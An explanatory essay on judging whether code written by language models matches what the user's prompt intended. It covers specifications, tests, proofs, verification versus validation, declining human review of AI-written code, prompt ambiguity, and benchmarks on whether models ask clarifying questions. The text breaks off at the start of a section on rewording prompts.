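# Checking whether generated code matches the prompt

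## Prompts, specifications, programs and checks

A prompt is a request in ordinary language, here one asking a large language model for a program. The code matches the prompt if it does what the person who wrote the prompt wanted, and this can be hard to check even when the prompt is one line long. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1,2,3,2,4], someone who wants one copy of each number expects [1,2,3,4], while someone who wants every repeated number removed entirely expects [1,3,4].

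A language model will typically answer with something like this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def remove_duplicates(x):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(x))
```

The inner part, `dict.fromkeys(x)`, builds a dictionary, a table that holds each key only once and keeps the keys in the order they were added. The outer part turns the keys back into a list. On [1,2,3,2,4] the function returns [1,2,3,4], because 2 is already a key when the function reaches the second 2.

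Most programmers would probably write the same line, and most users would be happy with it. But suppose the numbers identify survey respondents, and the user distrusts anyone who answered twice and so wanted [1,3,4]. The code runs without an error and returns a list with no repeats, but it leaves respondent 2 in the data.

### Programs and specifications

Let p be the program, x an input, and p(x) the output that p returns on x. An input–output pair (x, y) is any input together with any output, whether or not a program produces it. For example, the list [1,2,3,2,4] with the output [1,3,4] is one pair, and the same list with the output [9] is another. A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It amounts to the set S of all pairs it allows.

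A precise specification leaves no room for disagreement about whether a given behaviour is acceptable, according to *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008), a chapter of a textbook on software testing. Many official requirements fall short of that. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, quotes a warning that W. A. Hosier published in 1961 against requirements such as "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." That sentence does not determine a set S, because nobody can use it to decide which of the possible pairs belong in the set. A prompt is free-form natural language, which Boehm classes as "informal" specification. People need almost no training to write it, but it regularly leads to gaps, contradictions and misunderstandings.

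Programmers usually write a specification in two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input before the program runs, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output, given that input. In the example, "given a list of integers" supplies the precondition. "Remove duplicates" ought to supply the postcondition, and it yields two candidates:

- S_keep: every number in x occurs exactly once in y, and y contains no other numbers.
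- S_drop: every number in y occurs exactly once in x, and every number that occurs exactly once in x is in y.

Neither specification fixes the order of the output. For the input [1,2,3,2,4], S_keep allows both [1,2,3,4] and [4,3,2,1]. This is why a specification is a set of input-output pairs rather than a list with one right answer per input.

The program p satisfies S if, for every input x that meets the precondition, the pair (x, p(x)) lies in S. So p fails to satisfy S if it gives a wrong output for even one such input. It also fails if it crashes or runs forever on one, because then there is no p(x). S does not restrict what p does on inputs outside the precondition. For example, the generated function stops with an error when given a list of lists, because Python does not accept a list as a dictionary key. This violates neither specification, because both cover only integers.

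(Real programs also change files, send messages and alter data in place. The notation can accommodate this if x includes the state of the machine before the run and y the state after it.)

The generated code satisfies S_keep but not S_drop. No program can satisfy both, because on the input [1,2,3,2,4] S_keep requires a 2 in the output and S_drop forbids it. Somebody has to choose between them, and the choice depends on another set, I, which contains the input-output pairs the user would accept. Nobody has written down all of I.

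### Tests, assertions and proofs

A test runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with an answer that somebody fixed beforehand. Each reading of the request gives its own test:

```python
assert remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,2,3,4]   # keep one copy
assert remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,3,4]     # drop repeated numbers
```

The Python keyword `assert` stops the program with an error if the condition after it is false. The generated code passes the first line and fails the second. A test therefore checks whether (x, p(x)) is acceptable for one x, so the choice of x matters. Both readings give [5,7,9] for the input [5,7,9], so the generated code passes that test whichever one the user meant. Only a list with a repeated number can distinguish the two readings.

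More tests cover more inputs, but rarely all of them. Pezzè and Young consider a function that only adds two 32-bit integers. It has 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and testing them all at one nanosecond each would take roughly 585 years. (Their chapter gives 30,000 years, an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) `remove_duplicates` has infinitely many possible inputs, because a list can have any length.

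A runtime assertion checks the postcondition itself, inside the program, each time the program runs. The programmer places it after the line that computes the output y and before the line that returns it. For the two readings the assertions are:

```python
# S_keep
assert all(y.count(n) == 1 for n in x)
assert all(n in x for n in y)

# S_drop
assert all(x.count(n) == 1 for n in y)
assert all(n in y for n in x if x.count(n) == 1)
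```

Here `y.count(n)` is the number of times n occurs in y. The S_drop pair is Lahiri's, with the variables renamed. If the user with the survey had put it into the generated function, the call on [1,2,3,2,4] would have stopped with an error at the first S_drop line, because the output contains a 2 and the input contains two of them. Assertions are more convenient than tests because nobody has to work out the right answer for that list in advance. But an assertion is only as good as its condition. The S_drop pair accepts [4,3,1] but also [1,1,3,4], which the user may well consider wrong. A specification is too loose if it accepts unwanted outputs and too strict if it rejects acceptable ones.

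Assertions take time to run. For a list of 100,000 different numbers, the first S_drop line scans the whole list once for every number, which makes ten billion comparisons, while the function being checked goes through the list once. An assertion also catches an error only on an input that somebody supplies, so an error that affects only lists with repeats could go unnoticed until a year after release if no such list turns up sooner.

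A proof covers every allowed input at once by reasoning about the code instead of running it. The generated function, for example, can be proved to meet S_keep. `dict.fromkeys` starts with an empty table and reads the list from left to right. The claim to prove is that, after any number of elements, the keys in the table are exactly the numbers read so far, once each. This is true before the first element, when there are no numbers and no keys. Suppose it is true at some later point, and the next element is n. If n is already a key, the keys stay the same, and if n is new, it is added once. The claim still holds in both cases, so it holds after the last element, however long the list. The keys are then the numbers in x, once each, as S_keep requires. The function cannot be proved to meet S_drop, because [1,2,3,2,4] is a counterexample.

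People make mistakes in such arguments when programs are longer, so they leave the checking to a verifier, a program that checks a proof that code satisfies a specification on every input. Lahiri names Dafny, F\* and Verus as languages built for this purpose. The programmer writes the preconditions and postconditions in a formal notation next to the code, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them, often using an automatic solver for logical formulas. If it fails, the code may be wrong, or it may be correct but the verifier could not find a proof. Pezzè and Young call a technique "pessimistic" when it can reject correct programs in this way, and "optimistic" when it can accept faulty ones, with testing as their standard example.

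### Verification and validation

The proof for S_keep has no gaps, but the user with the survey still has the wrong list. For decades, software engineers have distinguished verification, which is checking that a program satisfies a given specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification or the program is what the user wanted. In 1984 Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions that textbooks and lecture courses still repeat: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

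Pezzè and Young distinguish verification from validation by what the checker compares. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a specification and some code. Both are written down, and a machine can often compare them. Validation compares a description with somebody's needs, which they write necessarily involves human judgement and the chance of misunderstanding and disagreement. The generated function passes verification against S_keep, but the same code fails validation for one user and passes it for another.

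Running a test can be verification or validation. If the expected output comes from a specification, the test verifies the program against that specification for one input. If the user sees [1,2,3,4] and objects that respondent 2 should be gone, the same run serves as validation. Pezzè and Young note that people use "testing" loosely for both.

Boehm's 1979 paper treats validation as part of the engineer's job. He argues that an engineer who accepts an arbitrary set of specifications and turns them into a correct program has not met their full professional responsibility, which includes helping to arrive at an appropriate specification. One of his examples is an order-processing project whose programmers did, by his account, a beautiful job of structured programming but spent too little effort defining what the system as a whole was for. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and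 more frustrating to use than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced.

### Why the question has grown

The programmers on that project at least wrote their own code, so somebody had read every line. That can no longer be assumed with coding agents, which are language models that plan, write, run and revise code with little supervision. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90% of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes it. A firm that sells a coding model is hardly typical, but accepting generated code with little or no review is common enough to have a name, "vibe coding", which Lahiri credits to the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy.

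The best evidence on how faster code writing affects code review comes from a single mid-sized software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026, while management was trying to double output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before they enter the shared code, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%.

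No wave of bad code appeared in the company's records as a result. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since such counts miss defects that nobody has found yet. This limitation matters a great deal when checking code against a prompt, because developers undo a change only after someone notices that it is wrong, and a function that keeps one copy of each number when the user wanted none will not crash.

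Other data also suggest that coding agents add to the burden of review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. He and colleagues also found longer reviews, but no extra rounds of revision. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular public repositories and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a recorded review, 59% were reviewed only by other agents. People probably read somewhat more of these changes than the figures suggest, since a maintainer can look through a change and approve of it without leaving a comment.

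## What it means for code to match a prompt

A program p matches a prompt if, for every input x in scope, the pair (x, p(x)) lies in I, the set of input–output pairs the user would accept. An input is in scope if the user expects the program to handle it, which for `remove_duplicates` means any list of integers. The definition has the same form as satisfying a specification, with I in place of S. Anyone can work out whether S allows a pair, but I depends on the user, so the generated function matches the prompt for a user who wants one copy of each number but not for the user with the survey.

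The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computational system as a stack of levels, with intention at the top, followed by specification, algorithm, program, machine code and the running machine. Correctness is a relation between one level and the level above it. A proof of correctness relates the program to its specification, while matching a prompt is a relation between the program and the intention, whether or not anyone has written a specification in between.

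Four things could determine the set I: the literal words of the prompt, what the user had in mind, what a competent reader would take the words to mean, or what the user actually needs. For most prompts all four give the same set, so telling them apart requires slightly unusual cases.

### Slips in the prompt

Suppose a user with a list of Celsius temperatures writes, "Convert these to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and subtracting 32." No program can both follow this formula and convert the temperatures correctly, because the correct formula adds 32. For example, the user's formula turns 20°C into 4°F instead of 68°F. A program that adds 32 would do what the user plainly wants.

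An account of specifications by Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science, helps explain why a prompt's literal wording does not decide whether code is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Turner as writing that "something is a specification when it is given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a program conflicts with its specification, the programmer changes the program, but if it conflicts with a mere description, somebody corrects the description. Suppose the model adds 32. The program conflicts with the prompt, but the user will keep the program and, if they care at all, correct the prompt, as they would a description.

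Turner admits that the definition is an idealisation, because people also revise specifications, for instance when they find that one doesn't capture what the client wanted. Prompts are an extreme case, as users write them quickly and rewrite them often. *BeSpec* (2026) separates the "written intent" from the "true intent" and notes that most methods for refining generated code treat the written intent as correct. The result can be coherent, well-made code that solves a slightly different problem from the one the user meant.

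A competent reader would catch the slip about Fahrenheit, but some slips can't be detected from the prompt. Suppose the user wants to flag all payments above £100 but types "above £10". Any competent reader would take the request to mean £10, so `amount > 10` is a reasonable response, even though it flags many payments the user didn't want flagged. The code matches the prompt as a competent reader would understand it, but not what the user had in mind.

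I think the second verdict is the right one on whether the code matches the prompt. Asking what a competent reader would understand is a good way to judge whether the model interpreted the prompt reasonably, which matters when assigning blame or comparing models on test problems with no user to consult. But it does not tell the user whether they can rely on the output.

### Undecided users and changed minds

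That leaves the user's mind as the obvious source of I. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the meaning of an informal request as the set of input–output pairs that the user intends. If the text is ambiguous, the set follows "the reading the user has in mind". The paper adds that no machine can check a specification against this set directly, because only the user knows it.

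But users often haven't thought about a particular input. Someone who asks for a function that returns the most common number in a list may not realize that [1,1,2,2] has two. If they don't care which one it returns, I contains both answers, 1 and 2. Or they may say, when asked, that a tie should return both numbers or an error. Defining I by what the user *would accept*, rather than by what they were thinking when they wrote the prompt, covers both cases.

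It does not cover a user whose answer would change from day to day or with how the question is worded. For that user there is probably no fact yet about whether ([1,1,2,2], 1) belongs in I. Until the user decides, the program neither matches nor fails to match on that input, and a definite pass or fail from a check rests on a choice the user hasn't made.

A user may also change their mind after seeing the output. Suppose someone asks for sales figures by month, looks at them, and then says they want them by week. If they needed weekly figures all along and typed "month" out of habit, the program never matched what they wanted, and the output revealed the mistake. But they may have wanted monthly figures until they noticed a spike in March and wondered which week it came from. In that case the program did match, and what they wanted changed afterwards. The complaint sounds the same either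 way. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether the user would have rejected monthly figures when they wrote the prompt, and the user may not be able to say.

The set I is therefore most naturally fixed at the time of the prompt, and anything the user comes to want later is a new request. A pair belongs in I only if the user would accept the output while understanding what is in it. The user with the survey might glance at [1,2,3,4], see no repeats and carry on with the analysis, but that pair belongs in I only if they would accept the output knowing that respondent 2 is still there.

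### Needs in the world

The user with the survey wants trustworthy results, and the program is a means to that. In a series of papers in the 1990s, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how such a need relates to a program. Zave recalls that basic issues puzzled them, and that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood those issues better. Their answer appeared in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997).

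It rests on three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, defines briefly. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. Domain knowledge describes how the world is, whatever the machine does. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

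E, S ⊢ R

where E is the domain knowledge, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S together. Nothing else about the world may enter the argument. If the deduction needs another fact, that fact belongs in E, where somebody can check it.

Jackson's running example is a lift, and the figures are his:

- R: a lift travelling up to a floor stops within half an inch of it. (The half inch is added for illustration.)
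- E: the sensor at the floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor switches off.
- S: when the sensor comes on, switch the motor off.

The program reads only the sensor, not the car's position, and controls only the motor. But if it satisfies S and E is true, the car stops 0.25 inches below the floor, so R holds. If the brake wears until the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops, the program still satisfies S on every journey, but the car overshoots the floor by 3.75 inches and passengers trip on the way out.

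Sometimes no program can meet a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no specification S, together with the facts about such equipment, entails that requirement. The customer would need different equipment before any code could meet it.

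A false premise of this kind contributed to a fatal accident in September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a storm. The control system treated compression of the landing-gear struts as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground, and kept the spoilers and reverse thrust locked until the struts compressed. This is a sensible precaution, because reverse thrust in the air is catastrophic. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left one touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The system did not release the spoilers and reverse thrust until then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, says that the braking software operated according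 to its specification.

The software was one of several causes. The crew approached about 20 knots faster than the recommended landing speed, with a tailwind above the permitted limit, and water on the runway made the tyres slide. According to the accident report, the aircraft also needed more runway than it had in those conditions. Still, for nine seconds the program failed to do what was needed, even though it was doing what its designers had asked for.

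When deciding what the user would accept, it seems better to take their beliefs about the world as given and treat whether those beliefs are true as a separate question. For example, the survey user believes that a repeated number means that one person answered twice. If two members of a family shared a number, a function that returns [1,3,4] would still match the prompt, even though it throws away two honest answers. If the set I instead contained whatever serves the user's need, a match would depend on facts that no one could find by inspecting the prompt, the code or the user's wishes. The lift program would match for years and then stop matching because a brake pad had worn thin.

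The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A user who misremembers the Fahrenheit formula also has a false belief, and might accept 4 as the conversion of 20. But that user stated the aim as well as the method, and 4 does not meet the aim, whereas the survey user never mentioned honest answers. A good programmer would still ask about shared numbers, and Boehm would count asking as part of the programmer's job.

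### Similarity, equivalence and tests

Researchers who compare models have thousands of programs to score and no user to ask about each one, so they use a proxy, usually comparing the program with a reference solution or running tests.

The crudest comparison is of the text. BLEU, a metric that researchers borrowed from machine translation, counts the short sequences of words or symbols that two texts share. CodeBLEU also compares the grammatical structure of the code and the flow of data through it. *CODE-DITING* (2025) objects that such metrics cannot directly assess whether code works, and that they penalise correct programs that differ from the reference. It is easy to produce an example:

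```python
def remove_duplicates(x):
    y = []
    for n in x:
        if n not in y:
            y.append(n)
    return y
```

This returns the same output as `list(dict.fromkeys(x))` for every list of integers, but the two have almost no text in common. The opposite failure, where nearly identical code behaves differently, is worse. For the survey user, `[n for n in x if x.count(n) == 1]` is correct. Changing one character, so that `==` becomes `>=`, makes the line return the list unchanged, duplicates included, because every number in a list occurs in it at least once.

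Models do make errors as small as one wrong symbol. *IntentCoding* (2026) gives an example in which the user's request concerned even numbers. DeepSeek-Coder correctly checked whether n was even, but then started a loop at 1 instead of 2. Including the user's constraint in the prompt raised the model's score for the correct symbol from 0.242 to 0.359, but the model still produced the wrong one.

Textual similarity to reference solutions may help rank models, but it doesn't help a user check a single program. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, compares each program with several reference solutions and keeps the highest CodeBLEU score. Models with higher scores tended to write more programs that worked.

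Comparing behaviour is better than comparing text. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input, but requiring generated code to be equivalent to a correct reference program is too strict when the user would accept several outputs. If the order of the list does not matter to the user, a function that returns [4,3,2,1] matches their prompt but is not equivalent to one that returns [1,2,3,4]. Programs can also fail to be equivalent because of inputs that nobody cares about. Given [[1],[1]], a list of lists, the loop above returns 1, while the version with `dict.fromkeys` stops with an error, so the two are not equivalent even though they agree on all lists of integers. The reference may also implement the wrong reading of the prompt. A benchmark author who meant "keep one copy" could well have used the generated function as the reference. The function would then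 be equivalent to the reference but would still leave respondent 2 in the survey.

Passing a test suite comes apart from match whenever the tests miss an input on which the program goes wrong. Dai and colleagues give a neat example from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The task is to return the largest index i at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or -1 if there is no such index. (Python counts positions from 0.) They consider a mutant, a deliberately faulty version of the program, that behaves like this:

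```python
def can_arrange(numbers):
    i = len(numbers) - 1
    while i > 1:
        if numbers[i] < numbers[i - 1]:
            return i
        i = i - 1
    return -1
```

The loop runs backwards through the list but stops at index 2, so it never compares the first two numbers. The function still passes a suite of two tests: [1,2,4,3,5], which should give 3, and [1,2,3], which should give -1. But on [6,0,1,2,3] it returns -1, when the right answer is 1.

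### Change requests

So far we have assumed that the user starts without any code. More often, users want to change an existing program, and then the words of the prompt are only a small part of the request. For example, a request to fix a bug is also a request to leave everything else unchanged. Lahiri calls this kind of request "change intent" and argues that it includes the existing code, tests and specifications as well as the description of the change.

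Let q be the old program and p the new one, and let D be the set of inputs on which the user wants different behaviour. Then p should meet two conditions:

- for every x in D, the pair (x, p(x)) lies in I;
- for every other x in scope, p(x) = q(x).

Suppose a user says that the faulty `can_arrange` "misses a drop at the start of the list". D contains the lists whose only drop is between the first two numbers. Changing `i > 1` to `i > 0` corrects the output for all of these lists and changes nothing else. A model might instead rewrite the function from scratch and return `None` rather than -1 when there is no drop. This fixes the bug but breaks any other code that checks for -1. The user would reject this rewrite, even though nothing in their sentence ruled it out.

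The second condition is a presumption, though, and the user can have good reason to drop it. The old program may contain other bugs that the user has not noticed and would not want to keep. Existing tests can also include a bug's output as the expected answer. Somebody may have run the faulty function on [2,1,3], seen -1, and saved that as the expected answer, when the right answer is 1. A model told to keep every test passing then cannot fix the bug. Existing code and tests are usually good evidence of what the user wants, but they are not conclusive.

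Some changes leave D empty. One of Lahiri's examples is "add caching", which means storing results so that the program doesn't have to recompute them. The user wants the same outputs, but faster. If y included only the output, a model that changed nothing would meet both conditions, so y must also include the running time. Another of his examples is translating old programs from C into Rust. The old program gives far more information about I than the prompt does, and equivalence to a reference is close to the right standard, although hardly anyone would want the translation to reproduce the crashes.

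### Whether match comes in degrees

By the definition, match is all-or-nothing, so code that gives even one unacceptable output on an input in scope does not match. Programmers still say that some code "mostly works", and the faulty `can_arrange` is an example, since it is right far more often than it is wrong. Given five different numbers, it fails for 4 of the 120 possible orders, or one in 30. With ten numbers, it fails for 9 of 3,628,800 orders, or about one in 400,000.

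But these figures are for lists in random order, and the prompt does not specify how often each input will occur. Suppose each list contains meter readings, starting with the last reading of an old meter and continuing with rising readings from its replacement, as in [6,0,1,2,3]. The function fails on every such list. The degree of match therefore depends on the inputs the program will receive, which may be unknown to everyone, and on how much harm each error does. Counting the constraints a program meets does not solve this problem. *IntentCoding* reports that models do worse as users add more constraints, so partial success is common, but a program that meets nine constraints out of ten is unacceptable if the tenth was "do not delete the originals".

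For this reason, I would treat matching as a yes-or-no question and separately describe which inputs fail and what happens when they do. A user can often accept a program that does not match the prompt, as long as they know where it fails.

Some wishes are matters of degree. Jackson's list of things that people call requirements includes an operator interface that is "easy to learn". The user would accept an interface that takes ten minutes to learn, reject one that takes a month, and hesitate over some in between, so the boundary of I is not exact.

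## Why a prompt leaves the program open

A prompt rarely determines the whole set I. It may use a word with two meanings, set a limit without an exact value, omit a case, or contain conflicting instructions, and each defect needs a different repair.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, omission and contradiction

Lexical ambiguity means that a word has more than one meaning that fits. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, use a prompt that amounts to "Keep only the strings that contain the given pattern." A pattern may be a literal piece of text or a regular expression, a notation in which a full stop stands for any character:

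```python
[s for s in strings if pattern in s]            # literal text
[s for s in strings if re.search(pattern, s)]   # regular expression
```

Given the strings "abc" and "a.c" and the pattern "a.c", the first line returns only "a.c" and the second returns both. Grammar can also make a prompt ambiguous, even when every word is clear. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Output the square of A + B". For A = 2 and B = 3, the result is 25 if the square covers the sum and 7 if it covers only A.

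A vague term has one meaning but no exact boundary. Take "List the customers who ordered recently":

```python
[c for c in customers if c.days_since_order <= 30]
[c for c in customers if c.days_since_order <= 90]
```

A customer who last ordered 60 days ago appears only on the second list. The user has to pick a number for "recently", and may not have had one in mind. Explaining the word would not help, because everyone knows what it means.

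Omissions are harder to spot, because nothing in the text looks odd. Two natural programs for "Return the name of the student with the highest score" are:

```python
max(scores, key=scores.get)
sorted(scores, key=scores.get)[-1]
```

Here `scores` is a dictionary that maps names to scores. If Ana and Ben both have 9 and Ana comes first in the dictionary, the first line returns Ana and the second returns Ben. A programmer could write either line without noticing that it determines which tied name is returned. Both lines stop with an error if the dictionary is empty or contains "absent" in place of a score, and the user may have wanted the program to handle these cases without stopping.

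Some prompts leave out a requirement without giving the reader any reason to suspect that it is missing. Yang and colleagues took a benchmark task that asked for the product of a number's odd digits and shortened it to "return the product of the digits". For 3526, the correct answer is 15 under the original prompt and 180 under the shortened one.

A contradiction leaves no acceptable program at all if the user insists on every word. An example is "Return the three largest numbers in their original order, largest first":

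```python
sorted(x, reverse=True)[:3]               # largest first
[n for n in x if n in sorted(x)[-3:]]     # original order
```

Given [5,9,1,7], these return [9,7,5] and [5,9,7]. More detail would not fix this prompt, because the user has to drop one of the instructions. The Fahrenheit request with the wrong formula also contradicted itself, but the user's aim made it obvious which part to drop.

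### How people fill the gaps

A colleague who received these requests would usually write acceptable code anyway. Paul Grice explained part of the reason in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperative and gives as much information as the purpose requires, and they use this assumption to infer what the speaker meant. A teacher who asks for the top student without mentioning ties probably expects none, or doesn't mind which tied student is chosen. Someone who wanted regular expressions would probably have used the term. The colleague can also ask if a guess seems risky.

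Lahiri contrasts this with a language model, which resolves ambiguity by matching statistical patterns in its training data, with no grounding in what the particular user wants. This contrast is a little overstated, because a model also uses any context in the prompt, and the most common reading is often right. Grice's listener would also take "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy, since a user who wanted something less usual would probably mention it. But a colleague may remember that people who answered twice spoiled last year's survey, and the model has no access to that information unless somebody writes it down.

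### Measuring openness by sampling

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce different programs. Researchers use this variation to estimate how open the prompt is. They sample several programs, run them all on the same inputs, and group together the programs whose outputs agree on every input. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) calls these groups semantic clusters. Finding more than one cluster suggests that the prompt has more than one reading.

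Suppose ten samples for "given a list of integers, remove duplicates" turn out like this:

| Behaviour | Samples | [5,7,9] | [1,2,3,2,4] | [3,1,3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep one copy, original order | 6 | [5,7,9] | [1,2,3,4] | [3,1] |
| keep one copy, sorted | 3 | [5,7,9] | [1,2,3,4] | [1,3] |
| drop repeated numbers | 1 | [5,7,9] | [1,3,4] | [1] |

All the programs again give the same output on the first input. On the second, the program that drops repeated numbers gives a different output from the rest. Only the third input shows that three programs sort the list. The number of groups therefore depends on the inputs as well as the prompt.

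A common measure of the spread is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in each group. Shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 1.3 bits. The entropy is zero if all ten programs fall into one group and about 3.3 bits if no two behave alike. ClarifyGPT, an early system of this kind, treated a prompt as ambiguous whenever the entropy was above zero, then asked the user a question based on how the groups differed.

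Spread among the sampled programs can also be a false alarm, because the user may not care about the order of the list, or a group may reflect a bug rather than a second interpretation of the prompt. Yang and colleagues sampled five programs for each HumanEval task and counted the pairs whose test results differed. For GPT-4, an average of 14% of pairs differed even on the clear prompts, compared with 28% on ambiguous rewrites of the same tasks.

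### When every sample shares one wrong reading

Missed ambiguity is the more serious problem. Jia and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for a function that deletes "repeating" connections between the nodes of a network. The intended function removed every connection that occurred more than once, just as the survey user wanted every repeated number removed, and the prompt included an example that showed this. All 20 sampled programs kept one copy of each repeated connection. Their entropy was zero, and they all failed the example. The model consistently got it right once the prompt included the sentence "Only keep connections that appear exactly once in the input."

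Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, measured how common such agreement is. They used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and sampled ten programs per task from each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B). Depending on the model and the type of defect, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. All ten shared the same wrong behaviour on 23% to 55% of the tasks, compared with roughly 10% for the original wording.

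Some of these failures are hardly the model's fault. One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest *integer*, which few people would have guessed. A user who wanted the largest integer would still get the wrong program, and comparing ten samples wouldn't reveal the error because they would all be identical.

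Drawing more samples can uncover a reading that the model rarely produces, but not one that it never produces. If the survey user's reading has a one-in-ten chance, as in the example above, ten samples would all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a reading that occurs one time in a hundred. Richter and Papadakis estimate that drawing that many for each of the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $13 for ten samples each.

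A model sometimes interprets an ambiguous prompt differently when it has to use a different notation. Dai and colleagues studied a HumanEval task that asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, but doesn't say how to handle an empty word. They had Qwen3.6-Flash translate the task into logic, and 13 of the 22 valid translations required the answer True when the second word is empty. Only two formed a group that required False. The researchers then had the model use two small artificial languages. Eight of ten translations agreed on False in one language, and all ten agreed on True in the other. At least one of these large majorities must differ from what any given user wants.

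### Whether models notice and ask

A system that asks questions only when its samples disagree has the same blind spot. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, using a second model to play a user who knew the intended program. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, asking questions raised the share of correct programs from 36% to 51%, still far below the 76% that the model achieved with the original wording. Across the benchmarks, the system wrote a wrong program without asking a question on between 11% and 50% of tasks. When it did ask, it could ask about the wrong thing. For example, if two wrong programs differ only on empty lists, the system asks about empty lists, even if the mistake is elsewhere.

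Other researchers test whether models ask for missing details on their own initiative. HumanEvalComm was an early benchmark for this, but Fang and colleagues point out that it did not record which detail was missing from each prompt. To build ClarifyCodeBench, they deleted one to three details from each of 419 programming-competition problems and wrote down the question that would recover each one. They told the models to ask whenever a requirement was ambiguous, and otherwise to return code.

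Each problem called for 1.65 questions on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 per problem, and slightly fewer when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5 asked 0.70 and solved 41.1% of the problems, compared with 52.5% when it had the full text. Models that answered without extended reasoning were best at asking about missing units and decimal places. None of them asked about more than 12.5% of the missing rules for comparisons and ties, the kind of rule missing from the request for the top student.

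These scores may overstate the harm from missing information, because some deletions left the information the program needed in the prompt. In one problem, a stack starts with 100 cards, and Fang and colleagues deleted only the sentence guaranteeing that the stack never runs out. The faulty program began with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text, so the failure looks more like a misreading of the prompt than a result of the deletion.

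Agents can do a lot of work on a wrong assumption before anyone notices. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints in 48 tasks. It tested five models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and manage its work. How often the agents asked for clarification depended partly on the harness. They asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, but in 26.6% in the fourth.

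The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete prompts and in 12.5% when the goal was missing. Huang and colleagues never replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to wait counted as a failure. They estimate that full answers would have raised the 12.5% to 36.6%. When a constraint was missing instead, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with the full prompt, but none of those runs respected the constraint. The study's design partly explains this, because the agents couldn't knowingly obey a rule they hadn't seen and the tasks included tools that broke it. Still, a user who saw only the finished work would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

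Older models did not do well when asked directly whether a prompt was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 often caught more than 96% of ambiguous prompts, but about half of the prompts it flagged were clear. It would have scored about the same by flagging every prompt.

Training can probably make models better at asking for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained to do this asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions, and in 84% of all cases it correctly judged whether a question was needed. The instructions were general requests, not programming tasks.

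A coding agent can also fill some gaps by reading the existing code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compares what agents establish before writing code with a list of what they should have established. The agents did best on the intent and scope of the change and worse on the structure of the surrounding code, where Claude Code covered 54% of the expected points and Codex 42%.

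### Rewording the prompt

Two prompts that express the same request have the same set I. If they produce programs that behave differently, either the user would accept both behaviours or at least one program does not match its prompt.

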